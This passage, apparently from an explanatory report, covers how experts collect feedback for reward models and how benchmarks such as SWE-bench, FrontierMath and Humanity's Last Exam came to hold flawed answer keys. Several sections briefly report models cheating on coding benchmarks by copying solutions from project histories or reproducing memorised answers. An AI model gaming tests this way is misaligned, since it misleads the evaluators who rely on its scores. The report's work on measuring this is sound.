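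*Autorubric* (2026) describes a system that learned from criteria curated by experts, using 402 requests with an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria each. The average rubric score rose from 0.774 in the first round of training to 0.825 in the third and then declined. Expert criteria can therefore serve as a reward, but a higher score does not prove that the answers improved in ways the criteria left out. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) likewise propose rubrics guided by specialists for tasks whose results software cannot check.

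### A collection procedure

The findings about workers suggest a way to collect feedback, although developers have tested only parts of it on AI outputs:

| Choice | Finding about workers | Evidence from AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Settle ambiguous cases in the guidelines | Pradhan and colleagues' image labellers were more accurate with examples of ambiguous cases | Partly tested: a small, uncertain gain in *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
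| Show worked examples before practice | Doroudi and colleagues' search workers did better after reading examples | Extrapolated: the delivery game tested examples and practice together |
| Require workers to pass a lesson | Liu and colleagues obtained more precise labels with gated instruction | In use, but the effect is extrapolated |
| Have workers check facts | People tend to accept plausible intermediate answers | Tested with other tools: a clear gain in *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
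| Include hidden repeats | Workers' standards can shift without their noticing | Tested as a measure of consistency, not as a way to improve a reward model |
| Record reasons | Reasons help to separate mistakes from differences of opinion | In use, but the effect is extrapolated |
| Discuss disputed items | Chen and colleagues' workers corrected errors that voting left in place | In use, but the effect on reward models is extrapolated |
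| Keep every worker's label | Two careful workers can hold different views | Tested: helped reward models recognise disputed pairs |

Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of answers to search questions and hires 50 specialists, so that each judges 200. Before the main job, the developer and a few specialists could separately label the same 100 pairs, discuss their differences and rewrite the guidelines. These pairs should include known traps, such as a fluent answer that stops at an intermediate result.

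New workers would then study two worked comparisons. Each would show how to find the claim that decides the question, check it in a source and choose an answer. One would pair a long, wrong answer with a short, correct one. After practice with explanations, workers would take a test with both obvious and borderline pairs. The developer should use the borderline pairs to decide who needs more training, and remove people only if they keep failing the obvious ones.

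Each worker could see 20 earlier pairs again with the two answers swapped. Someone who always chooses the answer on the left would then contradict every earlier choice. Twenty repeats are too few to judge one worker, but the 1,000 from all 50 workers would give a fairly reliable estimate for the group.

Workers should write a short reason for each choice and name the claim or passage that decided it. When a language model classified annotators' reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), about 90% mentioned the substance of the answers and only 5.9% mentioned style. The researchers attribute this to their instructions to concentrate on substance. But workers may not notice that length has influenced them, or may give the reason they think the developer wants. The developer could check this with pairs in which one answer is a padded version of the other. If workers regularly prefer the padded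 version, they favour length, whatever reasons they give.

At least two people should label a sample of the pairs independently, then discuss the pairs they disagree on and some they agree on, since both may have made the same error. *Cheems* (2025) describes a team of 29 professional annotators who work similarly. Two people label each item independently, discuss discrepancies using the guidelines and pass unresolved cases to other teams. Each annotator completes about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes, so the method is practical for salaried staff but expensive.

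After workers discuss their labels, the developer should store both the original and the revised versions. If one worker had missed a fact, the training data should include the revised label. If the workers still prefer different levels of detail, it should include both workers' labels.

To test the lesson, the developer could give it to a random half of the workers, as with gated instruction, and have both halves label the same pairs. The developer would then train a reward model on each half's labels and test both models on separate pairs that specialists had checked and discussed. A few unusual workers could produce a difference by chance, so the developer should repeat the training with different subsets of workers from each half.

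## Human judgement in testing AI systems

Developers test AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Usually, experts write the questions and answer keys, a filter removes questions that current models can answer, reviewers check the rest, and people or software grade the models' answers. Each benchmark question is in effect a gold question for a machine, so if its key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point.

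### How filtering concentrates errors

Benchmark makers remove easy questions because a test that every model passes cannot show which model is better. But a model can fail a question because it is hard or because the answer key is wrong. If an expert writes the *Blade Runner* question and enters *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* as the answer, every model that correctly answers *Solar Lottery* will be marked wrong, and the filter will keep the question as a hard one.

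The following numbers are illustrative. Experts submit 1,000 questions, and 5% of the keys are wrong. Models answer 70% of the sound questions correctly, and match a wrong key 2% of the time. The filter keeps only the questions that the models fail, which leaves 285 of the 950 sound questions and 49 of the 50 with wrong keys. The share of wrong keys has risen from 5% to 49 / 334, or about 15%. In general, it is

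share of wrong keys = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

Here e is the share of submitted keys that are wrong, a is the models' accuracy on sound questions, and m is how often they match a wrong key. Better models make the problem worse:

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 49 | 9% |
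| 70% | 285 | 49 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 49 | 34% |
| 97% | 29 | 49 | 63% |

Filtering raises the share of questions with a wrong key from one in 20 to about one in seven, so reviewing is more efficient after filtering than before. But if reviewers check the 334 remaining questions and find half of the wrong keys, about 8% of the keys in the finished test would still be wrong, more than the 5% the experts started with.

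The same arithmetic applies to an unfiltered benchmark. As models improve, flawed questions make up a growing share of those the models still fail.

### How developers screened SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix faults in real software, using problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a user's description of the fault. Automated tests, hidden from the model, then check that the fault is gone and that nothing else has broken. Programmers originally wrote these tests to check one particular fix, so they can reject a different fix that works equally well.

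In one problem, users could set an option that the software then ignored. The hidden test required the program to show a warning with exact wording that the programmers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 problems for such flaws:

1. OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 problems carefully and used them to test and train the developers, who received detailed feedback. Only those who passed could take part.
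2. Three developers separately rated each problem from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions.
3. OpenAI discarded a problem if any one of the three gave a rating of 2 or 3, or flagged another major issue.

This removed 68.3% of the problems. Developers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, some for both. From the problems that remained, OpenAI selected 500 to form SWE-bench Verified, including as many as possible that would take a programmer more than an hour.

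OpenAI acknowledged that its rule of discarding a problem after a single flag probably removed sound problems as well. Suppose three developers each spot 60% of flawed problems, wrongly flag 10% of sound ones, and err independently. The rule would remove 94% of the flawed problems and 27% of the sound ones. A majority vote would remove 65% of the flawed problems and 3% of the sound ones.

Even the stricter rule leaves many flawed problems if most of the original problems are flawed. Under the same assumptions, if 60% were flawed, the rule would discard 67% of the 1,699 problems, close to the actual figure, and about 12% of those kept would still be flawed.

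### What the 2026 audit found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. These were the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82:

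| Flaw | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the solution | 49 | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. |
| Tests check for work that the description does not ask for | 26 | The original fix dealt with three faults, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. |
| Other flaws | 7 | |

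The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which a strong model often failed and which were therefore more likely to be flawed than the rest. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 / 500, or about 16%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because o3's consistent success on a problem shows only that the tests accept at least one solution. They could still reject other good solutions or accept incomplete ones. Auditing a random sample of the 362 as well would have given an estimate for the whole set.

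The second team reviewed only the flaws engineers had reported, so it could remove false alarms but not find flaws everyone had missed. This is one reason to treat 59.4% as a minimum. On the other hand, OpenAI was auditing problems its own model had failed, so it had some interest in blaming the test.

The flaws limit what scores can measure. If nobody could pass the 82 flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest score a system could earn fairly would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which put it about three percentage points below that limit.

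Some models knew about the problems from their training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that introduced it. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce descriptions or solutions of certain problems from memory. A model can therefore pass a flawed problem because it saw the answer in training. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

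### The replacement had the same flaws

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Software first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five trained engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

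Both reviews covered only the tasks that the software had flagged, so the two figures are not independent estimates. Nobody examined the other 445 tasks in the same depth, so neither figure would include any flaws that the software missed. The reviews may also have counted too many tasks as broken. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks. The software may have been very accurate, or engineers who knew that each task was under suspicion may have expected to find something wrong. Including some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which ones, would have helped to separate these explanations.

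The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model with the higher rate fails about 144 tasks, but the broken 30% of the benchmark is about 219 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some of these had tests that were too lenient. This was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent review gave it to only 4.1%. Models may have passed others by cheating. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

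Tests that are too strict make models look worse than they are, and tests that are too lenient make them look better. These errors can partly cancel in the overall score, which then looks plausible even though many individual results are wrong. Filtering for hard problems removes tasks with lenient tests, because models pass them, but keeps those with overly strict tests.

### Questions that reviewers cannot quickly solve

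Checking the answer to a research-level mathematics question may take as long as solving it, whereas software engineers can test a proposed fix by running it. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of unpublished problems that typically take specialists hours or days. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity, but second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about one in 20 problems.

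The true error rate turned out to be far higher. In May 2026, the research organisation behind the benchmark announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after people had checked them, it released a second version that addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the numbers, from which the shares follow:

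| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

If 42% of the problems in the 2024 subsample also had errors, the second reviewers found only about one error in eight. The set changed after 2024, so the comparison is rough, but a low reported error rate can mean that reviewers missed errors. Second reviewers would have caught more if they had to solve each problem without seeing the key, but this would have taken hours or days per problem.

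Most of the errors could be fixed, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them small but critical. Correcting them raised all the models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. The original version was therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring how much mathematics they could do.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions from many academic subjects. They used the kind of filter described earlier, rejecting any question that leading models could answer. Experts reviewed the remaining questions in two stages, and then the public had a period to report errors.

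FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, audited the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025. *About accuracy in Humanity’s Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) explains that FutureHouse used one of its AI agents together with independent specialists to compare 321 answers with published research. The research contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%. Whether the remaining 20% were correct depended on how one read the question or the evidence.

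One of the contradicted answers named oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. Scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, all of which decayed almost at once. It is debatable whether it counts as part of the Earth, and it may not be a gas. A model that named a naturally occurring gas would have been marked wrong, and the question would then have passed the filter.

The review rules help explain how such answers passed review. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In that time, a specialist can judge whether a question is clear and looks difficult, but often cannot tell whether the answer key is right.

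Phan and colleagues responded by revising their paper and doing their own check of the questions' accuracy. They reported an error rate of 18%, well below FutureHouse's figure. Part of the gap may come from questions on which experts disagree, since each team had to decide how much contrary evidence makes an answer wrong. Both rates are far too high for a test meant to measure small differences between models. FutureHouse's figure covers only chemistry and biology, and the error rate may be different in other subjects, such as mathematics.

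The people who made and missed these errors were engineers, mathematicians and scientists, not anonymous crowd workers. They had the relevant knowledge, but some had too little time to use it, and others had to judge whether a requirement was obvious after already seeing it. Hiring better-qualified reviewers would not have solved either problem.

### How far expert graders agree

Many useful outputs, such as a legal memo or medical advice, have no single correct answer that software can check. OpenAI presents GDPval, its benchmark of professional work, as an alternative to tests like SWE-bench. Specialists write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. This avoids rigid tests but makes the benchmark depend on the reviewers' judgement.

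In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared a model's work with that of an expert in the same occupation, without knowing which was which. Professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If graders must pick one of the two, random choices would agree 50% of the time.

Two graders would agree 71% of the time if each were right about 82% of the time and their errors were independent. As in reward model training, such errors shrink the measured differences. A model that truly did better work than human experts on 30% of tasks would appear to win about 37% of comparisons, and one that truly did better on 70% would appear to win about 63%. Random grading errors therefore make a weak model look closer to human experts than it is and understate a strong model's lead.

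The calculation does not apply if the professionals valued different things or if most of them shared a bias, such as a preference for polished layouts.

A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller parts. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), 262 doctors wrote criteria for judging answers to 5,000 conversations about health. A language model, GPT-4.1, then decided whether an answer met each criterion. To test this grader, the researchers compared its verdicts with doctors' on 34 criteria that several doctors had endorsed. They used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so that a grader cannot do well by always giving the more common verdict.

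The automated grader scored 0.71 out of 1. In five of the seven subject areas, it matched other doctors' verdicts better than the average doctor did. This is better evidence that the doctors were inconsistent than that the model was accurate, because the standard was other doctors' opinions. The test also left out the great majority of the benchmark's criteria, each of which one doctor had written for one conversation, without a second doctor's opinion.

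In the SWE-bench Pro audit, a newer study from another field, engineers and AI-assisted reviewers agreed more readily that a task was flawed than on what the flaw was. They overlapped on the type of flaw in 74% of the cases that the agent review had categorised, and engineers gave a task several labels more often than the reviewers did. This disagreement matters more to a benchmark maker who wants to repair broken tasks than to one who only needs to remove them, because repairing a task requires knowing which part to change.

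### AI-written critiques

A long output takes time to check, and a grader may miss an error in the middle of it. A critique written by a language model can point to the sentence or line that looks wrong. Checking a specific claim is usually easier than searching the whole output, but some of the errors that critiques point out aren't real.

The benefit depends on how graders treat the false claims. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 outputs contain a serious error. A grader working alone finds half of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound outputs. A critic identifies 80% of the real errors and invents one in 20% of the sound outputs. One grader checks each claim, and accepts 90% of the real errors and 30% of the invented ones. Another accepts 95% of both kinds. Neither looks for anything that the critic missed. With these illustrative numbers, the results are:

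| | Real errors found | Sound outputs rejected | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 150 | 35 | 185 |
| With critiques, checking each claim | 216 | 42 | 126 |
| With critiques, accepting almost every claim | 228 | 133 | 205 |

The trusting grader finds the most errors but makes more wrong verdicts than the grader who has no help.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports on a model that OpenAI trained to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted faults into code written by ChatGPT and described them as if they had just found them, which gave the researchers examples with known faults. On code with naturally occurring faults, graders preferred the model's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The model also caught more faults than the contractors, but it invented some. Contractors who worked with the model caught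 about as many faults as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

The models in that study are now old, but the form of the help still matters. In 2025, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues found that search results and quotations helped people more than an AI system's verdict did. A grader can simply agree with a verdict but still has to decide what a quotation shows.

In the recent audits, AI helped with work that people found too slow or too difficult to do alone. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, engineers formed their own judgement from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they could see the AI analysis. They found more broken tasks than the agent review did, so they were evidently not just copying it. Epoch AI's final count of 42% was also higher than the share its AI-assisted review first flagged. But neither audit had a group review the same problems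 without AI help, so it is unclear how many of the errors people would have found anyway.

AI-assisted audits may also be less likely to find errors when the model makes the same mistake as the question's author. Reviewers have a reason to recheck a question when a model's answer differs from the key, but in these cases the model's answer matches the wrong key. Corrections will then tend to raise models' scores, as they did for FrontierMath, partly because the remaining errors are ones that mark models' wrong answers as correct. A benchmark maker can check for this by having specialists solve a random sample of the questions that models apparently got right, without seeing the key or any model's answer.

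A developer can plant errors to test whether critiques are helping a particular group of graders. The developer adds known errors to some sound outputs, leaves others unchanged, and gives graders accurate critiques of some outputs, false critiques of others, and no critiques of the rest. If graders reject many more of the unchanged outputs when they come with a false critique, the developer should show critiques only after graders have recorded their own verdicts.
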